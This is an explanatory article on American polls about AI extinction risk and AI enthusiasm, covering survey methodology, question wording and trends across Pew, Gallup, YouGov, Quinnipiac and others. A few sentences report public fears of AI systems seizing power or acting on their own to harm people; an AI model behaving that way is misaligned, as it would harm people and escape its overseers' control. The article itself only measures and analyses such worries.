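# Public opinion on AI doom and AI optimism, and how AI ranks against other political issues

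## What are AI doomerism and boosterism, and what can a poll measure about them?

AI doomerism is the view that advanced artificial intelligence is likely to kill humanity or permanently disempower it. AI boosterism is the view that AI will do great good and that companies should build it faster, under few restraints. Techno-optimism is a milder and broader form of the same hope. Both labels come from a dispute among specialists, but pollsters have since asked the general public about versions of both views, most often in the United States. Large shares of Americans say AI could be catastrophic, yet very few name it when Gallup asks what the country's most important problem is. This apparent mismatch comes partly from what the labels mean and partly from what a survey question can measure.

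### Where the labels came from

The word "doomer" circulated in the 2000s on internet forums about peak oil, among people who expected industrial society to collapse. Around 2018 it became a meme, one of a family of mocking "-oomer" cartoons modelled on "boomer". The word was later applied to AI, and according to TechTarget, people use "AI doomerism" more as a pejorative than as a name for their own views. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also complains that nobody agrees on the meaning. Its writer had assumed a doomer was someone who puts the chance of disaster above 80% or so, but got several different definitions after asking a few people at a party.

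The best-known public text on that side is much more sober. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

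The sentence doesn't give a probability, a date or an account of how the extinction would happen. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can sign it sincerely, because a 1% chance of losing everyone would justify a great deal of effort. That is presumably how people who build these systems could sign it. The statement is therefore about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Doomerism is the stronger claim that the bad outcome is likely.

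Organised boosterism began on Twitter in May 2022, when, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about extinction from AI. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, ran the account. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which argues from physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy. On this account, life is one product of that tendency, and intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation. Markets are also a form of intelligence, because they move resources towards whatever is useful to civilisation. Regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system and suppress the variety that adaptation needs,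 so society should let markets find the uses of a new technology and should speed up the process. A commenter under the post objected that a doctor who refused to treat a cancer patient, on the ground that the patient's nutrients ought to return to the ecosystem, could also claim to be following the "will of the universe".

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought the mood to a larger audience a year later with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, dated 16 October. Andreessen (2023) describes AI as a universal problem solver and declares that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls it a form of murder when people die because the AI that would have saved them was delayed. He says technology has faced a "demoralization campaign" for six decades, and "existential risk" comes first in his list of the campaign's names. His list of patron saints opens with the handles of the two people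 who wrote the e/acc notes. His argument about lives works only if AI saves more lives than it endangers, which is the point in dispute.

Researchers, investors and online writers produced all of these texts, and members of the public can share the fear or the hope without having read any of them. Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it a thousandfold, and the e/acc notes declare no particular allegiance to biological bodies. Someone who is glad that a chatbot explained his blood test need not agree with either. Similarly, someone can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity because the idea seems plausible, or because of a film, without having a view on how likely it is.

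The two camps also leave out some specialists. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a post from the same online circles, describes a third group, the "realists", who think AI poses serious risks but that extinction should not be a big worry now. Realists agree with doomers about the serious risks and with boosters about extinction. Doomers and boosters agree with each other that AI is advancing extremely fast. The industry does not fit entirely within the booster camp either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of frontier AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump resists one for fear of losing ground to China.

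### Concern, salience and attention

Three pollsters question Marlene, an invented American respondent. The first asks her a question that Quinnipiac University put to Americans in September 2026, quoted in Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" She says she is very concerned, and she means it. A month later, the second asks her to name the most important problem facing the country, and she says groceries, then the war. The third asks how much she has heard about AI in the past week, and she says not much, because she has been following a trial.

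Marlene's three answers are consistent because they measure different things. The first measures concern, which is how worried people say they are when a survey asks about something directly. The second measures salience, which is how much weight people give an issue relative to others when they choose priorities or decide how to vote. The third measures attention, which is how much people hear, read, search for or talk about a subject in a given period. Marlene scores high on concern and low on the other two. Her nephew, a programmer who reads about every new model but isn't worried about any of them, would score high only on attention.

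Confusing these measures leads to mistakes. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that a person's dislike of some use of AI doesn't clearly show whether it will affect their political behaviour. Existing surveys offer little evidence on this, since 88% of the questions in the review's database are about what people know or believe about AI and only 7% are about behaviour.

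### Who answers

A thousand respondents can represent more than 250 million American adults only if they don't select themselves. A probability sample chooses people at random. Pew Research Center, a research organisation in Washington, picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post, so nobody can volunteer. Opt-in panels recruit through online advertising, email lists and open sign-up. Their operators then usually weight the answers, counting some people more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education.

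Opt-in polls, which anyone can join, let in people who lie about who they are or click through without reading. An earlier Pew Research Center study estimated that these bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of widely used opt-in sources, and found that they lean towards positive answers, so their errors do not cancel out. Roser cites an extreme case in which a fifth of US adults under 30 in one opt-in poll called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question, the share was 3%. A few per cent of junk answers barely changes a finding of 60% but can badly distort one of 3%. This matters for polls on AI because the shares who put AI first among issues tend to be small.

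Langer Research (2026) lists eight studies in support of the view that weighting does not consistently repair the damage. Pew Research Center (2026) considers randomly recruited polls generally immune to bogus respondents, though it grants that they face other challenges. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random selection is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. Both sides have an interest in the question, since Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, a firm that runs both kinds of survey, and Pew has its own randomly recruited panel. Response rates lend some support to Enns and Marshall's argument. In the February 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of invited panel members replied, but the response rate was 3% counting everyone who had earlier refused to join the panel or had dropped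 out of it. If those few differ from everyone else in ways that weighting misses, random recruitment will not prevent a biased result. It still keeps out people who enrol themselves, an advantage that is hard to give up when measuring small percentages.

Most research on attitudes to AI does not use probability samples. Of the 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, from a database covering 2014 to 2023, 18% used probability samples and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

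### What the margin of error covers

Even a perfect random draw will miss the true figure by a little. For a share *p* among *n* people chosen at random, the usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

When *p* is one half and *n* is 1,067, the margin of error is 3 percentage points. If the pollster ran the same survey a hundred times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true value.

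Weighting widens the margin of error. For the 5,119 respondents in Pew's February survey, the formula gives a margin of 1.4 points, but Pew reports 1.6. Statisticians call the extra variability a design effect, and here it makes the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,750 people. The margin is much wider for small subgroups. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives 8 points for a subgroup of 160 people in a poll of 1,067. The margin is also wider for a change in a share between two separate polls, at about 4.2 points if each poll has a margin of 3.

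The formula gives a smaller margin of error for results near zero. A 2% result in a poll of 1,000 has a margin of only 0.9 points. Even so, a doubling from 1% to 2% between two such polls could be due to chance.

These calculations don't account for refusals, bad question wording or people who aren't fully truthful. Election results show a poll's total error. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, an analysis of 10,443 American general-election polls from 1998 to 2025, about 23% of the polls missed by more than their theoretical margin of error, whereas sampling error alone would give 5%. Some of that excess comes from late deciders and guesses about turnout, which don't affect polls about AI. But there will never be an official count of how many Americans fear extinction, so any remaining error in those figures goes undetected.

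### How the question shapes the answer

An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words, and the pollster then sorts the replies into categories. A closed question gives them a list of answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a test of both formats after the 2008 presidential election, when pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Of those who saw a list of five issues, 58% picked the economy. Of those asked the open question, 35% said the economy, and 43% named something that was not on the list. A list that includes AI reminds people of it, and a list that omits AI makes them very unlikely to name it. Ferrario and Stantcheva, in *Eliciting People’s First-Order Concerns*, favour open questions on policy because they do not prompt people with options that were not on their minds. Question order can still affect the answers to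 an open question, since more people will mention AI after a series of questions about it.

Whether a poll asks people to rate issues or rank them matters just as much. In a rating, respondents judge each item separately, so they can call every item "very important". Ortutay and Sanders report a question of this type from October 2026. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to growing the economy, and about half to promoting innovation. In a ranking, issues compete for one place or a few, so respondents have to choose among them.

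The exact wording of a question also affects the answers. Pew often gives two random halves of a sample different versions of a question, so any sizeable gap between the halves must come from the wording. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but 43% did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Adding a middle option, such as "equally concerned and excited", shrinks the shares at both ends because many people choose it, as 37% did in the Pew survey on AI that Roser cites.

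Agree-or-disagree questions are biased toward agreement because some respondents, especially the less educated and less informed, tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. Pollsters have used the 2023 extinction statement as a question of this kind. It also has respondents rate AI risk rather than rank it against other issues, so they can agree that it should be *a* global priority without putting it ahead of anything else. Agreement is therefore evidence of concern, but almost no evidence of salience.

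### Who pays for the poll

Universities, governments and polling firms survey the public about AI, and so do companies and advocacy groups with a stake in the results. A sponsor can get a favorable result without falsifying anything, by choosing the question, the audience and which findings to release. Dreksler and colleagues note that firms and political pollsters generally keep their AI findings private. A Center for AI Safety press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI threatens humanity's future as proof that the public was moving toward its view.

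*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how much a poll result can depend on who is asked. The wording of the extinction statement drew agreement from 70% of US voters in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and from about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. It drew agreement from 93% of 89 people who had come to hear Soares speak about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, surveyed before he spoke. Soares, who co-wrote the survey, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. The surveys were taken at different times, so the gaps are not purely an effect of who was asked, but people who choose to attend such a talk are not representative of voters, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. They also acknowledge that their question on the probability of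 extinction told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates. The expert survey from which they took the question did not include that assumption.

A sponsored poll can still be sound, and YouGov's sample of voters was at least meant to represent the country. To judge a poll, a reader needs the full questionnaire, with every question in its original order, and all the results. Readers can check the five surveys that Roser compares because their wording and results are all published, but a press release with a single percentage doesn't allow the same check.

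## How many people think AI could end humanity?

The share of Americans who think AI could end humanity ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on how the pollster asks. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of registered voters by the magazine The Argument, found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll of adults, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The polls were less than four months apart, and opinion rarely changes that much in so short a time.

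Several other results fall between them. The polling firm YouGov asked about the end of the human race in April 2023, and YouGov (2025) asked Americans a different question for Yahoo two and a half years later. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll that Politico commissioned in September 2026.

| Poll | Date | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
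|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | 53% very or somewhat likely |
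| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How large the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or larger |
| AI Policy Institute, in Kestin and Soares | July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agree |

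### Worry

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of people were concerned that AI could end humanity, 19% very and 27% somewhat. The question came last of three, right after one that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made some people more worried. After criticism, YouGov polled another 1,000 people the same month. This time it asked first about extinction in general, listed AI as one of nine possible causes, and put the quotation later. It didn't ask the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were. Again, 46% were concerned, 18% very and 28% somewhat.

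That is reassuring, although YouGov changed several things at once, and changes with opposite effects could have cancelled out. In the second poll, YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending humanity is worried about the end of humanity, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific scenario more believable than the general case that includes it. If so, simply naming AI in a question probably increases the concern people report.

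Quinnipiac's 73% consists of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. The "very concerned" share is twice what YouGov found in 2023. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The 73% therefore includes both people who expect a government to design a plague with AI's help and people who expect AI to seize power for itself.

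People can also give a worried answer about AI when they rarely think about it. In early June 2023, just after the extinction statement came out, Elsey and Moss ran a poll for the think tank Rethink Priorities and estimated that most US adults do not actively worry about AI's negative effects.

### Likelihood

In the Yahoo survey, 20% of adults called it very likely that AI will destroy humanity and 34% called it somewhat likely, for a total of 53% after rounding. Other answers in the survey are a reason not to take these figures literally. Respondents rated five predictions, and 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely that AI would grow too intelligent for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both likely, although the two predictions nearly contradict each other. People who answer this way seem to use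 "somewhat likely" for anything they can easily imagine.

YouGov also asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive, mostly negative or an equal mix, and 47% chose mostly negative. Since 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity, at least about 6% of respondents thought that outcome likely but did not expect AI's effect to be mostly negative.

In a Politico poll by the London firm Public First, 17% said AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, which press reports rounded to "about two-thirds". The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates the poll's findings, because Public First asked how large the risk was, not how people felt about it. Landymore also reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% who presumably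 didn't know.

The Argument's 27% is the lowest figure, and almost none of those voters named AI as one of their top two issues. The article doesn't quote the question or the answer options, so the figure is harder to compare with the others.

Rethink Priorities asked Americans for a numerical estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, rather than using words like "likely". The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, so many people see the danger as negligible while about half put it at one in seven or higher. Kestin and Soares give a median of 5% for 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment and set no end date, both of which should have raised their answers, so the public looks considerably more pessimistic than the researchers. Still, few people have practice estimating the probability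 of something that has never happened, and the answer options can shift their estimates up or down, so the 15% is best read as well above zero and well below even odds.

### Agreement with the extinction statement

Seventy percent of voters endorsed the extinction statement, but people can endorse it without thinking extinction is likely. Before the talk, 93% of Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience agreed with the statement, while only 57% put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% or more. So at least 36% of the audience agreed with the statement and put the chance below 40%.

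Some people who disagree with the statement still think AI could be dangerous. When Rethink Priorities asked those who disagreed why, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of these accepted that it might pose other risks. Another 7.9% thought AI was not a threat yet but might become one. Most of those who disagreed gave other reasons.

### Why the results differ so much

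Suppose Marlene, the invented respondent who told a pollster she was very concerned, puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15%. Without changing her mind, she can tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, tell Public First that the risk is moderate, agree with the extinction statement, and tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely. If everyone shared her view and answered the same way, the first three polls would report 100% and the last would report 0%.

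Whether a poll asks about worry or likelihood explains very little of the gap between 27% and 73%. In YouGov's second poll in April 2023, which asked the same people both questions, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. For some other causes, more people thought the outcome likely than were concerned about it. For example, 62% thought an act of God was a likely end for humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one.

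The choice of which answers to count explains much more of the difference between polls. Most headline figures combine strong answers with milder ones. Counting only the strongest answer lowers Quinnipiac's figure from 73% to 38%, Yahoo's from 53% to 20%, and Politico's from 63% to 17%. The "most Americans" in a headline about extinction may therefore include people who chose an answer worded "somewhat" or "moderate."

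Answers also depend on the outcome the question describes. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, which could happen without anyone dying, while YouGov asked about AI actually ending the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about that at about the time of Quinnipiac's poll. Even the share among liberals was 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for the whole country. Both firms asked how concerned people were, and did so in the same season, but they reach people in different ways, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

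Many Americans also say AI could cause harm less severe than extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. Because of that condition, someone who trusts companies to install the safeguards could agree without being worried.

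Yahoo's question also set no deadline, asking about anything that might happen "at some point in the future". YouGov's 2023 poll gives an idea of how much a deadline can matter, though it asked about extinction from any cause. Only 18% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 51% within a thousand years. The Yahoo figure would almost certainly have been lower if the question had set a deadline of 2050.

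Yahoo's respondents also had no "not sure" option. About 15% of Politico's sample seem to have had no view, and about 14% of respondents to a March 2026 YouGov survey on technology gave no answer on whether it might end the human race. If 15% of Yahoo's respondents had answered "not sure", drawn proportionally from both sides, the share who said AI was likely to destroy humanity would have dropped from 53% to 45%. If all of them had come from the "likely" side, it would have dropped to 38%, which is still above The Argument's 27%.

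Surveying voters instead of all adults doesn't close that gap. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, an average of about 65%, slightly above the 63% for all adults. Age makes a much bigger difference. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. A sample with too many young people would therefore overstate how many adults are concerned.

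A sample with too many AI users would also overstate concern. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often in 2023, 63% were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age could explain this gap if the frequent users were mostly young, so it doesn't show that using AI makes people fear it. Users and non-users were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons, which might suggest that users aren't just more anxious in general. But the young and the old were also equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from the effect of use.

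News events may have raised the numbers in September 2026. In the days before Public First began polling, a researcher left Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore recounts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the leading AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The Argument had finished its poll three months earlier. But Yahoo's 53% dates from October 2025, so high figures didn't depend on the September news. Answers to Quinnipiac's broader question, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, hardly changed between March and September.

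A split test on extinction, like Pew's on the Iraq war, could separate these explanations. In April 2023 YouGov ran a similar experiment on a six-month pause in some AI development. The wording made little difference, with support at 57% for a bare question, 61% when the question cited technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also gave the critics' reply. Yet the version that got 61% had got 69% in a YouGov poll earlier that month, which used a different sample and surrounded it with different questions. Since results can differ by 8 points even with the same wording, a gap of 5 or 10 points between two pollsters is weak evidence for any one explanation.

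Much of the gap between Yahoo's 53% and The Argument's 27% remains unexplained. The lower figure seems closer to the share of Americans who hold the doomer view that catastrophe is likely. Similar shares chose the strongest answers in other polls, with 17% saying "almost certain" in Politico's and 20% saying "very likely" in Yahoo's. A median estimate of 15% also means that at least half the public puts the odds at 15% or lower. These results suggest that between a sixth and a quarter of Americans are doomers in this sense. A larger group sees a real risk but doesn't expect catastrophe.

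### How belief has changed

Few pollsters have repeated the same question often enough to show a trend. Dreksler and colleagues say the lack of high-quality tracking studies is one of the main gaps in research on attitudes to AI.

The most useful series is YouGov's question about whether people are concerned that AI could end the human race. In April 2023, 46% were concerned. By the end of November 2024, that had fallen to 36% in a sample of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing trade site. The 10-point drop is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. Concern may have been unusually high in spring 2023, because YouGov's first poll came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause.

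The national share had probably passed its 2023 level by September 2026, but only because liberals had become more worried. Concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to the 61% already mentioned, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%, so the total must have risen unless moderates became much less worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide on a broader question later that month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. President Trump has dismissed the warnings about existential risk, which may have kept his supporters from becoming more worried as liberals did, though these polls can't show that it did.

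Polls that asked different questions can't fill in the missing years. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, which includes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. That figure can't be used to show a rise from the low of 2024 to the higher figures of that autumn, even though it falls between them. The difference between Yahoo's 53% and Politico's 63% doesn't show a 10-point rise in belief either, because one poll asked whether the destruction of humanity was likely and the other asked how large the risk was.

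### AI beside other ways to end humanity

The level of concern about AI is more informative when compared with concern about other dangers. YouGov's second poll in April 2023 asked how concerned people were about nine possible causes of extinction. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted in August 2025, asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose, from a different list, up to three causes they thought most likely.

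| Possible cause | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Picked among the most likely, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| World war | 66% | Not on the list |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI ("robots / artificial intelligence" in 2025) | 46% | 16% |
| Act of God ("a religious apocalypse" in 2025) | 42% | 12% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
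| Global inability to have children | 31% | Not on the list |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

Among nine possible causes of human extinction, AI ranked fifth by concern in 2023, but only seventh by likelihood, ahead of infertility and aliens. Nuclear weapons ranked first on both measures, and 70% of respondents thought they were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, but only 2% chose it when limited to three causes. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes. People evidently say they are "somewhat concerned" quite readily, and the 46% for AI must include some answers like these. When people had to choose, AI kept about a third of its share, which was much more than aliens kept but far less than nuclear war did, and it fell behind asteroids. The August 2025 list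 also included the bees dying out, which got 11%, and a zombie apocalypse, which got 3% and is a fair guide to how many people were joking or not paying attention.

Because respondents could pick only three threats, the results also miss some worry about AI. Only 12% of Democrats picked AI, compared with 18% of Republicans, which seems odd given how worried liberals were a year later. But 56% of Democrats picked climate change, while only 12% of Republicans did. A Democrat who fears AI as much as a Republican does may still use all three picks on nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic.

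Neither list shows how many people would think of AI unprompted. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of these dangers, has asked people to list three events, in order of probability, that could "potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". In its latest survey, 24% mentioned AI, robots or computers. Only 16% chose AI from YouGov's list, even though people are normally more likely to name something when it is listed for them. YouGov's list also included asteroids, volcanoes and solar flares, which competed with AI for the three places. The Observatory surveyed only 300 people, recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 5 points.

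## How many people are enthusiastic about AI?

Far fewer people are enthusiastic about AI than worried about it, and the stronger the enthusiasm a poll asks about, the fewer people express it. About a third of Americans say they are at least somewhat excited about AI, and about a third say it will do more good than harm in their daily lives. About one in six expects it to be good for society, and one in eleven is more excited than concerned. At most 8% give the most enthusiastic answer, that AI is developing too slowly.

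### Excitement and concern

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists all the results.

| Survey | More excited than concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
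| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

The share of people who were more excited than concerned about AI halved in under five years. Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 points. Over the same period, the share who gave the middle answer fell by 10 points and the excited share fell by 5. Concern rose by a net 1 point over the rest of the series.

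Pew worded the question differently in 2021, when it described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech. The change in wording can't explain the later jump in concern, because the December 2022 survey already used the current wording and found almost the same level of concern as the 2021 survey. It might explain some of the 3-point fall in excitement between those two surveys.

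OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and the open letter calling for a pause and the extinction statement followed in spring 2023. The survey series can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. But only 18% of adults told Pew Research Center in 2023 that they had ever used ChatGPT, so many of the newly concerned were probably reacting to what they had heard. AI became far more capable over the next three years, but the answers hardly changed.

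Pew's question measures whether excitement or concern is stronger, but people can feel a lot of both. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about each separately and found that 35% were excited about AI and 80% were concerned. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both. If Marlene, the invented respondent, is somewhat excited and very concerned, she belongs to Quinnipiac's 35% but not to Pew's 9%.

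Quinnipiac's 35% is a fair count of people who feel some excitement about AI, but it includes very few enthusiasts. Only 6% were very excited, while 38% were very concerned. The extremes were even more lopsided in an October 2026 Ipsos survey that Roser cites, where 2% called AI "extremely good" for society and 17% called it "extremely bad".

### What people expect AI to do

People's expectations of AI are somewhat more favourable than their feelings about it, though still negative on balance. In February 2026, 16% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI would have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. They were less pessimistic about its effect on them personally, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. Similarly, 70% of adults in Quinnipiac's March poll thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed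 people were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete.

Other polls about AI's effect on society as a whole give similar results. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 17% of adults surveyed in February and March 2026 expected AI to be good for the United States over the next ten years, while 42% expected it to be bad. When Annenberg surveyed mostly the same people again in June and July, the figures were 18% and 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so people can evidently turn against data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general.

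In a March 2026 poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 16% of respondents expected AI to have positive effects on society and 47% expected negative effects. YouGov recruits through an opt-in panel, but its result is close to those from the two probability samples.

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In 2026, only 9% said it does more good and 39% said it does more harm (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The share who said "more harm" had fallen from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 before rising again.

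Pew's series shows hardly any of this movement. Concern fell by only 2 points between 2023 and 2025, which could easily be chance. In both series, opinion in 2026 was about where it had been in 2023, but only Gallup's shows the public warming to AI in between. One possible reason is that Pew asks about a feeling and Gallup asks for a judgement about consequences, and people may revise a judgement more readily.

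Quinnipiac also found more pessimism in 2026. In April 2025, 44% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, and 38% expected more good than harm. By March 2026, 55% expected more harm and 34% expected more good. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the optimistic share by 4, so on balance the pessimists gained more from people who previously had no opinion than from former optimists.

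Fear of job losses may be part of the reason pessimism about AI has grown. In Gallup's survey, the share of respondents expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. On a similar Quinnipiac question, the share rose from 56% to 70%. General pessimism about AI also grew in both polls, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other.

### How a middle answer changes the result

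In all of these surveys, more people are negative than positive, but the size of the gap varies. The last column of the table excludes people who chose a middle answer or had no opinion, and shows how many of the rest were positive.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Positive | Middle answer | Negative | Positive among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% | 15% |
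| Gallup, May 2026 | Whether AI does more good or harm | 9% | 52% | 39% | 19% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Effects on society | 16% | 27% | 47% | 25% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Effect on society over 20 years | 16% | 31% | 40% | 29% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Effect on the US over 10 years | 18% | 35% | 39% | 32% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | More good or harm in day-to-day life | 34% | Not offered | 55% | 38% |
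| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Effect on respondents themselves over 20 years | 23% | 27% | 31% | 43% |

Gallup and Quinnipiac both ask whether AI does more good or more harm. Gallup lets people answer "equal amounts", and more than half do. Quinnipiac doesn't offer that option, and its poll has both the largest negative share in the table, 55%, and the largest positive share. Gallup's poll has a higher ratio of pessimists to optimists, at more than four to one, compared with 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Someone who wants to portray the public as gloomy could therefore cite either Quinnipiac's negative share or Gallup's ratio.

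Comparisons between polls give conflicting answers about which way the people in the middle lean. Quinnipiac's positive share is 25 points higher than Gallup's and its negative share only 16 points higher, which would suggest that most of Gallup's middle group would say "more good" when pressed. But Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, on which Americans are less gloomy. Compared with Pew's question about respondents themselves, Quinnipiac's positive share is 11 points higher and its negative share 24 points higher, which would mean that the middle leans towards harm. Only a split test, with the same question asked with and without a middle answer, could show which way these people lean.

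The middle answer can also mean different things. In Pew's question about feelings, "equally concerned and excited" is the only answer that fits people who feel neither emotion, so it groups them with people who feel both intensely. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* asked about AI's impact today, and a majority of Americans called it "mixed", while 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

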